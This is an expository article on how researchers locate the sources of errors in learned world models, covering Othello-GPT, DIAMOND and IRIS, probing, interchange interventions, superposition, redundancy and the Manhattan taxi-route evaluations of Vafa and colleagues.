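# Finding the source of errors in large learned world models

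## What a learned world model is and how one can be wrong

A learned world model is a neural network, or part of one, that has learned an internal representation of an environment from data and uses it to predict what comes next or to choose an action. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it. Researchers still argue about what the term covers. A survey, *World Models* (2026), defines one as a learned representation of environment dynamics that supports prediction, simulation and decision-making, which is broad enough for most uses. When such a model's output is wrong, the fault may lie in what the network represents, in how it uses that representation, or in the data it learned from.

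### Two kinds of world model

Some networks are learned simulators, trained explicitly to predict the next observation of an environment. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) presents one called DIAMOND, which predicts the next frame of a video game from the preceding frames and the player's actions. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in three passes to produce a frame. That frame becomes part of the input for the next one, so the simulation can continue without the real game. A separate network, the agent, learns to play inside the simulation. The developers collect some real play, train the simulator on it, train the agent in the simulator, and repeat.

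The agent therefore learns the wrong thing from any error in the simulator. Alonso and colleagues show such an error in IRIS, an earlier simulator that compresses each frame into a few discrete codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. In the game Asterix, where the agent is supposed to chase rewards and flee enemies, IRIS drew an enemy that became a reward in the next frame, then an enemy again, then a reward again.

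An implicit world model arises inside a network trained for another purpose, usually to predict the next word. The standard example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They wrote out Othello games as lists of moves and trained a small language model to continue the lists. The network never received a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorization does not explain this result, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed every game with one particular opening move (a quarter of the game tree) from the training data.

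### Reading and editing the numbers

Training sets a network's weights, which are numbers that then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer for a particular input. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that each layer reads from and writes to. The stream holds the sum of the encoded input and everything that earlier layers have added. In Othello-GPT, it is 512 numbers wide.

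Those 512 numbers define a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a property of the input or the world, such as "this tile is empty". The dot product of that direction with the activations measures how active the feature is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes features from components, the places where computation happens, such as a single attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text). Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). The directions then overlap, and one feature produces a false signal on another (interference).

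Nobody labels these directions, so researchers look for them with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to report whether each tile was black, white or empty. Their best probe, a small neural network, was wrong on 1.7% of tiles, compared with about 26% when they probed an untrained copy. Linear probes, which can only use plain directions, never got below 20% error. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained this by showing that the network encodes whether each tile is empty, belongs to the player at that step or belongs to the opponent, and that the representation is linear under those labels. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher trained it to read the wrong variable.

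A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution against concluding too much from presence alone. Testing for use requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher overwrites activations in the middle of a run and observes the output. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for one tile changed from white to black, then let the next layer run. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers still drew on unedited activations from earlier moves and partly restored the old board. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

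Learned simulators need the same treatment because they are trained to predict pixels, and nothing in them is labeled "ball". Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used probes to read object positions from both IRIS and DIAMOND. For models that run forward over many steps, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter test. An edit must produce the intended future as well as change the next readout, and its effect must differ from that of a random edit.

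### When a network counts as having a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns this practice into criteria. A network contains a world model if a simple function can read a simplified state of the world from its activations. It uses that world model if the state accounts for some aspect of the network's output.

The formal version treats the network as a function $f: X \to Y$ from inputs to outputs and cuts it at some layer. If $Z$ is the space of activations at the cut, then $f = f_2 \circ f_1$, where $f_1: X \to Z$ is everything before the cut and $f_2: Z \to Y$ everything after. The world $W$ produces inputs through an observation function $\alpha: W \to X$ (a camera, say). Let $M$ be the space of simplified states. A function $g: Z \to M$ reads a simplified state off the activations, while $\varphi_1: W \to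 M$ gives the simplified state that really belongs to each state of the world. The network contains a world model if, for every state $w$ of the world,

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w).$$

The simplified state can be computed from the world in two ways, which must give the same result. The first is to compute it directly. The second is to observe the world, run the first part of the network, and apply $g$, which serves as the probe, to the activations. Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. Otherwise, $g$ could work out the state by itself, and we would learn little about the network.

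Three further conditions rule out trivial cases:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function reads the same state from the raw input. This excludes more than one might expect. Statistics on which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model does not show that the network built it.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function reads the state from the output. A network trained to name the sentiment of a text has to represent sentiment.
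- It is *causal* if, for some aspect $A$ of the output, there are functions $h: Y \to A$ and $\varphi_2: M \to A$ with $h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$. In words, the simplified state is enough to predict that aspect, and the aspect must actually vary.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate the causal condition with a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the writer's sentiment. The network generated negative text when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

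Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately. A world model may explain part of a network's behavior while rules of thumb explain the rest, and it may hold only for some kinds of input. The criteria also describe only states, not how actions change them. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) includes actions in its scheme, which divides any world model into an encoder, which turns an observation into an internal state; a transition, which computes the next state from the current one and, if there is one, an action; and output heads, which turn a state into a frame, a reward or a choice of action.

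### Five places where an error can arise

A hypothetical small transformer is trained on walks through a house with four rooms. The hall is in the southwest, the kitchen in the southeast, the bedroom in the northwest and the study in the northeast. Doors connect the hall to the kitchen, the hall to the bedroom, and the bedroom to the study, but a wall separates the kitchen from the study. Each training text names a starting room and then lists moves, and the network must continue the list with a possible move. After "hall, east", the walker is in the kitchen and can only go west, but the network outputs "north", which the wall blocks. At least five different faults could cause this error.

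The world state may be missing or wrongly represented. Suppose the activations have no separate features for kitchen and hall, only one for "south side of the house". The network outputs "north" because that is a valid move from the hall, and a probe cannot distinguish the kitchen from the hall. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) gives two ways in which training leaves a variable out. The data may not identify it. For example, if every training walk stops on reaching the kitchen, the network never has to predict a move from there. Or the data may identify it, but learning it hardly lowers the training loss. In one of her test environments, the input sequences determined a certain coefficient, but she could not find it in any internal state she tested. She calculated that learning it would reduce the total prediction loss by about 0.3%. When she added an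 output head that had to predict the coefficient, keeping the data and the amount of training the same, the network learned it. She calls this analysis exploratory, and it covers only one environment. The two cases need different remedies because stronger supervision cannot recover a variable that the training signals never identify.

Othello-GPT may also be a case of poor representation. One version was trained on roughly 110,000 championship games, far fewer than the 20 million random games used to train another. The championship version made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of its tiles. These error rates are consistent with an inaccurate internal board causing the illegal moves, but they do not prove it.

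The network can also have good features for all four rooms but activate the wrong one. On "hall, east", the hall feature stays on. A probe reads "hall", and if a researcher overwrites it with "kitchen", the output changes to "west". A coincidence in the training data can cause this. If most walks that begin in the hall soon return to it, the word "hall" at the start becomes strong evidence for being there, whatever moves follow. The flickering enemy in IRIS looks like this sort of fault, since the simulator can evidently draw both objects. But the compression into discrete codes may have discarded the detail that distinguishes them, which would make it a missing state, or the error may come from the step that turns codes back into pixels. The frames alone are not enough to identify the cause.

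A model can also go wrong when it represents the right room but its later layers don't use that information. For example, the kitchen feature may be active while later layers choose "north" as the next move because "north" usually follows "east" in the training text. A probe then detects the kitchen, but swapping in another room doesn't change the output. In the extreme case described by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the activations have two parts, and the rest of the network uses only the part without the world model. This is more likely when a shortcut gets nearly every training example right, because knowing the room then improves predictions little. Quanta Magazine argues that today's generative models learn "bags of heuristics" instead of world models, and cites a network for Manhattan taxi directions whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. That contrast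 seems too strong for Othello-GPT, since later studies found both brittle heuristics and a board representation in it, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note.

With a wrong transition rule, the kitchen feature is on and the later layers use it, but the network has learned a door that does not exist, so it treats north from the kitchen as leading to the study. Overwriting the room with "bedroom" produces sensible bedroom moves, but "kitchen" still produces "north". The network can easily make this mistake because the training walks contain only possible moves and never show anyone bumping into a wall. Alonso and colleagues also trained DIAMOND on 87 hours of people playing the shooter Counter-Strike, and the resulting simulator has a fault of this kind, since it lets a player jump again in mid-air. They attribute this to players rarely trying it in the recordings, which gave the network too little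 evidence that the game ignores the second jump. That is plausible, but they did not retrain on altered data to check.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured the gap between how well a model encodes the state and how well it predicts transitions. In three trained copies of a simulator of a running robot, a probe could read the robot's speed from the encoded state with an $R^2$ of about 0.6 (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than a constant guess). When each copy predicted how different actions would change the speed five steps later, the $R^2$ fell to between −6.3 and −3.4, far worse than assuming that the actions have no effect. The activations as a whole had moved in roughly the right direction, so a general check on them would have missed the error. But the part that encoded speed had moved almost at right angles to the true change, and 1.7 to 2.6 times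 too far. The probe was a weak instrument for measuring the effects of actions, because even on real outcomes it recovered only 13% to 20% of the variation in those effects. Also, five copies of a simulator with another design, on the same robot, did not show the severe form of the fault.

Finally, the output step can be wrong. The model can represent the kitchen and its doors correctly, and its internal computation can favor west, but the last layer may still give "north" the higher score, perhaps because "west" is a rare word in the training walks. In a learned simulator, this step can have its own network. DIAMOND, for example, predicts rewards with a separate model, so a perfect frame can come with a wrong reward. A model can also predict rewards well but transitions badly, which is a worse problem. Vakalis compared five released sizes of another world model, TD-MPC2. The largest predicted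 rewards almost as well as any, but its transitions were the worst of the five and its task score collapsed.

These faults are hard to tell apart. A wrong transition at one step leaves the wrong room active at the next, so two moves later the error looks like a different fault. In an implicit world model, the parts themselves aren't clearly separated, because many layers build, use and revise the state in the same residual stream, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare to scratch paper.

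### Compared with debugging a program

If a programmer had written the house navigator by hand, it would have a variable called `room`. Its specification would be the floor plan plus the rule that every move goes through a door. The programmer could use a debugger to stop at the line where `room` took the wrong value, or where the program failed to use it.

A trained network has no named variables or fixed slots for them. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the network's behavior, so no single number in the stream has to mean anything. The researcher has to guess a variable and train a probe for it, and the guess can be bad, as it was with black and white in Othello.

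Othello and the house each have a specification outside the network, so anyone can check an output against it, but nobody has a complete description of the world a general language model is supposed to represent. The underlying problem, according to Barez and colleagues, is that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The training objective is a kind of specification, but it only requires good predictions on the training data, and a network with an imaginary kitchen door in its model of the house can meet it almost perfectly.

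An error in a learned world model also can't be traced to a single line of code. Every layer adds to the same running total, so a wrong output usually has many contributors, most of which are not the source of the error. Elhage and colleagues compare their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. This makes the task sound slightly easier than it is, because a learned model, unlike a compiled program, has no original source code to recover.

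A researcher does have complete access to the model. Challagundla and colleagues reduce the field's methods to three operations: read an activation, optionally overwrite it, and observe the effect. In the house example, these operations are enough to distinguish an unused kitchen feature from a wrongly active hall feature, provided someone has already thought to look for features that represent rooms.

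## Why the source of an error is hard to locate: the theoretical arguments

Complete access to a network is not enough to tell which part of it caused an error. Some of the general arguments for this rest on theorems or exhaustive counts on tiny networks, while others are closer to conjecture. Most of them rule out one method of fault location (finding the component, time step or training data responsible for an error) but not another.

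### Different mechanisms with the same output

In the house example, two different networks could output "north" from the kitchen. One has learned a door to the study that doesn't exist. The other has learned the right doors, but its faulty last layer raises the score of "north" whenever the kitchen feature is active. The two networks can give identical scores on every walk the house permits, in which case nobody could tell from their outputs which one needs a repair to its transition rule and which to its output step.

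The argument has two premises: different internal mechanisms can compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and a fault is a property of the mechanism. It follows that outputs, however many one collects, do not fix the fault. The second premise is close to a definition, and the first has a cheap proof. Cut the network into $f_1$ and $f_2$ as before, and take any reversible re-encoding $r$ of the activations at the cut. Then

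$$f = (f_2 \circ r^{-1}) \circ (r \circ f_1),$$

so a network with re-encoded activations computes exactly the same outputs. A skeptic could call this mere bookkeeping, since only the storage format has changed.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a more substantial example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They used networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and output its color, so a single picture shows a network's output for every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues took a second network with the same architecture and random weights, and trained it to produce a skull picture that looks identical to the first. They trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights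 to reduce the error.

Each hidden neuron can also be displayed as a picture, and these pictures differ between the two networks. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the copy, the pictures are disorganized patches for 12 layers and become symmetric only at the output. Changing certain single weights in the bred network makes the skull wink or changes the height of its mouth, while such changes in the copy only distort the picture.

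*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the general point that two representations can be observationally equivalent and still disagree under intervention. This shows decisively that outputs alone are not enough to locate an error, but it is no objection to examining the network's internals. Outputs can also rule out many possible sources. If the house network had wrongly kept its hall feature on, it would offer "east" from the kitchen as well as "north", because the hall has a door on its east side. A network whose only error was the imaginary study door would not offer "east" there.

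### The fractured representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues draw a bolder hypothesis from the skull, that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces that it uses in different contexts, and entangled if pieces that should be independent affect each other. They call the ideal opposite a unified factored representation.

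If large world models are like this, their errors are not stored in any one place. The house network might store the kitchen's doors twice, once for walks that start in the hall and once for walks that start in the bedroom. Someone who repaired the first copy would leave the second unchanged, and might accidentally change the study's doors.

The evidence from pictures is good but limited. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a butterfly from Picbreeder, where the network trained by gradient descent has asymmetric activation patterns that do not follow the butterfly's structure. Features need not line up with neurons, so the trained copy of the skull might look orderly along other directions. Kumar and colleagues tested this by re-expressing the activations along their main directions of variation, and by moving the weights in random directions. The copy still looked fractured,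 while the bred skull still changed in meaningful ways.

Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence from language models. In all three trials, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. A single adding mechanism would make the same mistake if the part of the network that reads the sentence passed it a wrong number of geese. The result is therefore not the clear evidence of separate mechanisms that they call it, and their own skull example shows that a network's output doesn't reveal its internal structure. GPT-4 no longer made the error, and they concede that they cannot tell whether the mechanisms merged or remain separate but cover more cases.

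The comparison behind the pictures is also unusual, because human visitors shaped the Picbreeder networks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that the site favored networks in which small changes produce variations that people find compelling. Gradient descent has no such preference. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that it can still find well-organized solutions, but only for a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether more data or newer architectures reduce the fracturing. Their experiments show that a network can produce the correct output for every input and still be fractured inside, but whether large models are fractured, and how badly, remains a conjecture.

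### Superposition and interference

A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network with more features than that must represent some of them with overlapping directions, which is called superposition. As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This overlap would occur even in a network without fractured circuitry if it had more features than dimensions, though Kumar and colleagues suspect that fractured circuitry is the underlying cause.

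The price of overlap is interference, which a small calculation makes concrete. Let $t$ be the direction for the true state of the world and $u$ the direction for a wrong one, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.65 between them (an angle of about 49 degrees). Then $u = 0.65t + 0.76e$, where $e$ is a direction perpendicular to $t$, because $0.65^2 + 0.76^2 \approx 1$. Suppose the network writes the true state with strength $w$, and the rest of its activity happens to add noise $n$ along $e$. The activation is $a = wt + ne$, and the two states read

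$$a \cdot t = w, \qquad a \cdot u = 0.65w + 0.76n.$$

The wrong state wins when $0.65w + 0.76n > w$, which means $n > 0.35w/0.76 \approx 0.46w$.

With $w = 10$, the wrong state has a reading of 6.5 without any noise, and noise above 4.6 is enough to raise that reading above the true state's. With $w = 5$, noise above 2.3 is enough, so halving the strength of the true state halves the noise needed. If the two directions were perpendicular, the noise would have to exceed $w$.

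Suppose an error occurs with $w = 5$ and $n = 3$, so that the readout is 5 for the true state and about 5.5 for the wrong one. Restoring the strength to 10, reducing the noise to 2, or making the directions perpendicular would each correct the output. The cause could therefore be the component that wrote the state too weakly, the components that produced the noise, or the training that placed the directions so close together. Each of these may be working normally, and the "noise" may even be a correct signal for some other feature. A researcher who stops after finding one component whose change removes the error has found only one of the causes.

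The arithmetic is certain, but only experiments can show how often real errors arise this way. To cause an error, the noise has to point in the right direction, and random noise in 512 dimensions typically has only about 1/23 of its length along any given direction. Systematic interference from other features is a more likely cause, and researchers have measured it in a small network trained on taxi routes.

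### Several explanations can pass the same causal tests

If researchers can't answer the question from outputs alone, they might be able to answer it by intervening on the network. A common test is the interchange intervention. In the house example, a researcher suspects that certain activations represent the current room. They run the network on "hall, east", which ends in the kitchen, and replace those activations with their values from "hall, north", which ends in the bedroom. If the suspicion is right, the network should now output the moves available from the bedroom, south and east. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

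In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can get a perfect score on such tests. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

There is more than one way for a network to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. It could check that at least one input is true and then exclude the case where both are. Or it could look for "first without second" and for "second without first", and accept either. Suppose the network wrongly answers "true" when both inputs are true. Someone who assumes the network uses the first method will look for a broken detector for "both", but a network that uses the second method has no such detector.

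Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the trained network and found 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. They then reversed the order, first finding circuits (sub-networks that compute the function with everything else removed) and then interpreting them as sets of logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, each with about 536 consistent interpretations on average.

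Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the interchange test. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. But training one network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that alternatives are fewer when a network has more to compute.

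These counts probably overstate the disagreement. The circuit search does not require a circuit to be minimal, so two of the 85 may differ only by a neuron that contributes nothing. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network may run it in both. The networks are also tiny, but the team still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger one trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

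Méloux and colleagues matched each step to a group of neurons, but a network may spread a variable across a whole layer. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. Usually the map is linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a theorem about what happens without that restriction. It has five premises:

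- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer retains all the information about the input.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that solves the task passes the interchange test perfectly on the network, because a complicated enough map can produce the match by itself. The activations identify the input, so the map can compute from them any variable the algorithm uses. It can also turn a swap into activations that give the answer the algorithm predicts, since some activations lead to each output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

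They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In their language-model task, a sentence describes one person giving something to another, and the model must name the recipient. Flexible maps perfectly aligned a simple algorithm with models that still had random weights and could not do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

Their experiment on a small network that compares pairs of inputs poses an even greater problem for locating faults. With linear maps, the accuracy for some variables fell sharply in the third layer, as if the information had moved or changed form there. With flexible maps, the drop disappeared, so the layer that seemed to hold a variable depended on the type of map used.

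The theorem is sound, but it applies only when researchers place no limit on the map. This is a good reason to follow Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's rule that probes must be simple. Testing on new cases also helps, since the flexible maps in the language-model task failed on names they had not been trained on. Neither remedy is complete, because linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the network itself, so even they may learn part of the task.

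Using only simple maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either, because Méloux and colleagues use only groups of neurons in their counterexamples. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them predict and control the network's behavior. For debugging, that works as long as the explanations lead to the same repair, but the two recipes for "exclusive or" lead to different repairs.

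### Redundancy and compensation

Another way to test a component is to remove it, or replace its output with a correct one, and see whether the error goes away. This works if the component's contribution is necessary for the error. But networks can contain several components that do the same job, in which case no single one is necessary, and the error may remain even after a faulty component is removed or its output corrected.

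Suppose a walk ends in the kitchen and the house network writes the kitchen feature with strength 2, but two attention heads each wrongly add 3 to the hall feature. The hall feature is then stronger, 6 to 2. Correcting either head alone still leaves it stronger, 3 to 2. Someone who tests the heads one at a time will conclude that neither causes the error, although correcting both together removes it.

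Compensation makes the source even harder to locate. If a second head writes "hall" only when the first is inactive, removing the first has no visible effect, even though that head caused the whole error in the original run. Similarly, after researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal board, later layers partly restored the old position.

The 85 perfect circuits in the "exclusive or" network also suggest redundancy, since a network with many self-sufficient parts can lose some of them without its output changing. If the fractured representation hypothesis is right, redundancy would be common in large models too, because splitting a concept leaves several partial copies of it.

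This argument weakens negative results much more than positive ones. We can conclude that a component had some role if removing it changes the output, but we learn little if the output stays the same. Testing combinations would reveal the two heads, but the number of tests rises quickly. One hundred components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

### Correlates and missing labels

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, lists probes' detection of correlations as a problem. In the house, for example, the kitchen has only one door, so every walk that enters it does so by going east, while every walk that enters the hall does so by going west or south. A probe trained to distinguish the two rooms can score 100% on all those walks by reading the last move, without necessarily finding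 a representation of rooms.

A probe finds whatever predicts its label in the data. Because other variables predict the label as well as the variable of interest does, a high score does not show which one the probe has found. An edit along the probe's direction could change the output even if the probe has found a different variable, such as the last move, because later layers may well use that variable.

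Better data can weaken this objection considerably. For example, walks that start in the kitchen have no last move, so they would expose the false probe. But researchers must first think of the companion variable, which is difficult. A more powerful probe makes the problem worse because it can memorize the answers. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers have proposed several remedies, such as controlling for the probe's capacity to memorize or measuring how its accuracy rises with its complexity, but never agreed on one.

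Another weakness of both interchange interventions and probes is that, without a labeled list of the network's variables, researchers must guess which ones to look for. The network may even use concepts that people have no name for. A search may therefore find no fault only because nobody thought to test the faulty variable. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Even for "exclusive or", they counted 56 equivalent formulas with a depth limit of three.

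This makes the fault hard to find in practice, but it doesn't prove that the fault can't be found. Researchers can always add more candidates, and some methods propose them automatically, though someone still has to work out what each one represents.

### Would a hand-built model be easier to debug?

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that world models made of named variables are not inherently easier to interpret than deep learning systems. Its example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, and either of those can make the sidewalk wet and therefore slippery. The diagram seems easy to read largely because its nodes have English names. An algorithm that learned the same diagram from data would produce nodes without names, and someone would have to find out which of them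 stood for rain.

Forum users disagreed about how far this applies. Some pointed to game engines and epidemic simulators, which are large models of the world that people wrote and can maintain. One noted that a neural network may do clock arithmetic by a roundabout method based on waves, while the obvious Python program is far easier to follow. Another replied that such a program is a poor guide to anything as complex as vision because it has no unlabeled parameters. This user thought it would be fairer to compare an image classifier with 100 million weights to one made of 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names, where the Python would be only slightly easier to understand.

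At equal size, the symbolic model probably has an advantage. Programmers can sometimes prove things about discrete code, and the variables in a hand-written model have names. Those names can mislead, since in many ordinary bugs a variable no longer matches its name. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to write by hand a model with the abilities of a large network. Once an algorithm has to learn the model's structure, most of the names disappear and the advantage becomes only a difference of degree.

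A compromise would be to push a neural network toward readable structure during training. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, from the same forum circles, argues that weak pressure barely helps and strong pressure severely impairs the system. It estimates that useful sparsity (keeping only a few parts of the network active or connected) requires 100 to 1,000 times more computation for training. That figure comes from a forum argument and deserves caution, but the trade-off is plausible.

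*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues, more optimistically, that a perfect understanding of an AI's world model would be enough for alignment (making the AI pursue what its designers intend), even without any insight into the AI's plans or goals. The designers could find the concept they care about in the world model and direct the AI toward it. They could also discard the rest of the AI and train a new decision-making part on top of the world model.

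The post gives two reasons to think such an understanding is achievable. First, useful concepts may be features of the world itself, so different minds would converge on them. Second, many parts of an AI need access to its world model, so the model should store its contents in a consistent format. Someone who worked out the format could then read everything at once, without looking for variables one by one.

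If that is right, the lack of a labeled list is a temporary problem. But the post's author admits that current models do not appear to keep their knowledge in one unified place, since edits to a fact in a language model fail to carry over to related facts. The author suspects that researchers have not yet looked in the right way, or that unified world models only become useful at higher levels of ability. The first explanation is hard to refute and the second is a prediction, so neither helps much with present systems. Even a perfect reading of the world model would miss faults in the layers that use it.

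## Tests from the outside: tracing errors to time steps and subtasks

Researchers can narrow a world model's error down to a kind of situation, a subtask or a time step without reading its activations. They give the model inputs, let it run forward for many steps (a rollout) and record its outputs. These tests can't identify the internal part responsible, because networks with identical outputs can contain different faults.

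### Why legal moves are weak evidence

The obvious test is to count how often the model's top prediction is legal, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. This test can miss errors, as the four-room house shows. The kitchen and the study each have a single door, on the west side, so "west" is the only legal move from either room. A network that confuses the two rooms passes every one-move test there. The legal moves differ only after that step, because going west from the kitchen leads to the hall, which has a north door, while going west from the study leads to the bedroom, which does not.

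Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, designed tests to address this problem for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They prove that a model has recovered such a world if it always predicts exactly the right set of next moves. But a model that is nearly always right may have recovered almost nothing. Their example is a seven-column variant of Connect Four in which play continues until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that ignores the board and gives every column the same probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

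The remedy comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. If a description of the world has no redundant states, any two states differ in at least one continuation, though it may be many moves long. The shortest continuations that separate the kitchen from the study have two moves, such as "west, north".

Vafa, Chen and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. Their compression test checks whether a model treats two routes to the same state alike. On a street map, it has four steps:

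1. Choose a state, which consists of the current intersection and the destination.
2. Choose two different routes that lead to that state.
3. Let the model generate 30 continuations after the first route, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%.
4. Check whether the model also gives each of those moves a probability above 1% after the second route. The pair scores 0 if any move falls short and 1 otherwise.

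The average over many pairs and states is the compression precision. A companion test, called distinction, uses pairs of routes that lead to different states, so some continuations are valid after one route but not the other. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the right route and rejects after the other. Distinction precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts after only one route that are in fact valid after only that route.

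### The taxi models

The main application is to transformers trained to give directions in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text lists an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. New York's taxi records contain only where each ride began and ended, so the team constructed the routes. One training set used shortest paths, another used shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks.

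The models looked excellent on ordinary tests. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid for pairs of origin and destination absent from training, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next move | Intersection read by a probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
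|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression score is a strict measure, however. If each continuation has about 50 moves, 30 continuations give a pair about 1,500 chances to fail, so independent disagreements on one move in 2,000 would fail about half of all pairs. A disagreement can also be as small as a drop in probability from 1.1% to 0.9%. When the team compared only the next move, the random-walk model scored 100%.

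The test gives a first hint of where the errors occur. In the shortest-path model, compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

To see what map a model's routes imply, Vafa, Chen and colleagues had the model produce routes between 6,400 random pairs of origins and destinations. An algorithm then drew a map from the routes. It starts with the real intersections and no streets, and adds real streets for as long as a route follows them. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds an imaginary street labeled with the turn's compass direction. It ends the street at the nearby intersection that lets the rest of the route continue longest without another error. Limits on the length of a street and on the number of streets at an intersection keep the algorithm from adding a street for every mistake.

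The map built from the random-walk model's routes has streets labeled northwest that run east, and flyovers that cross other streets. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and mislabeled turns in them at the model's error rate. The map built from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional mislabeled turns alone don't explain the errors in the model's map.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are very far from recovering the true street map, but their control doesn't rule out another explanation. A model could represent the streets correctly but track its position incorrectly. Its next directions would then fit the wrong intersection, and the algorithm might connect the two places with an imaginary flyover. The control doesn't reproduce this error because it mislabels a single turn and leaves the rest of the route correct. Researchers later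 had to examine a taxi model's internals to distinguish a wrong map from an error in position tracking.

The detour test measures the practical effect of a model's errors. The model gives directions one move at a time, and each move has a fixed probability of being replaced by a random legal one that keeps the destination within reach. Quanta Magazine loosely described this as blocking streets. The shortest-path model produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its moves, and 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of its moves.

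The random-walk model fails half of the compression tests and implies a map with impossible streets, yet it still navigates under constant interference. Many of its inconsistencies must therefore matter little for navigation. The shortest-path model is fragile, but its training routes contained no detours, so its failure may come partly from unfamiliar inputs rather than from a bad map.

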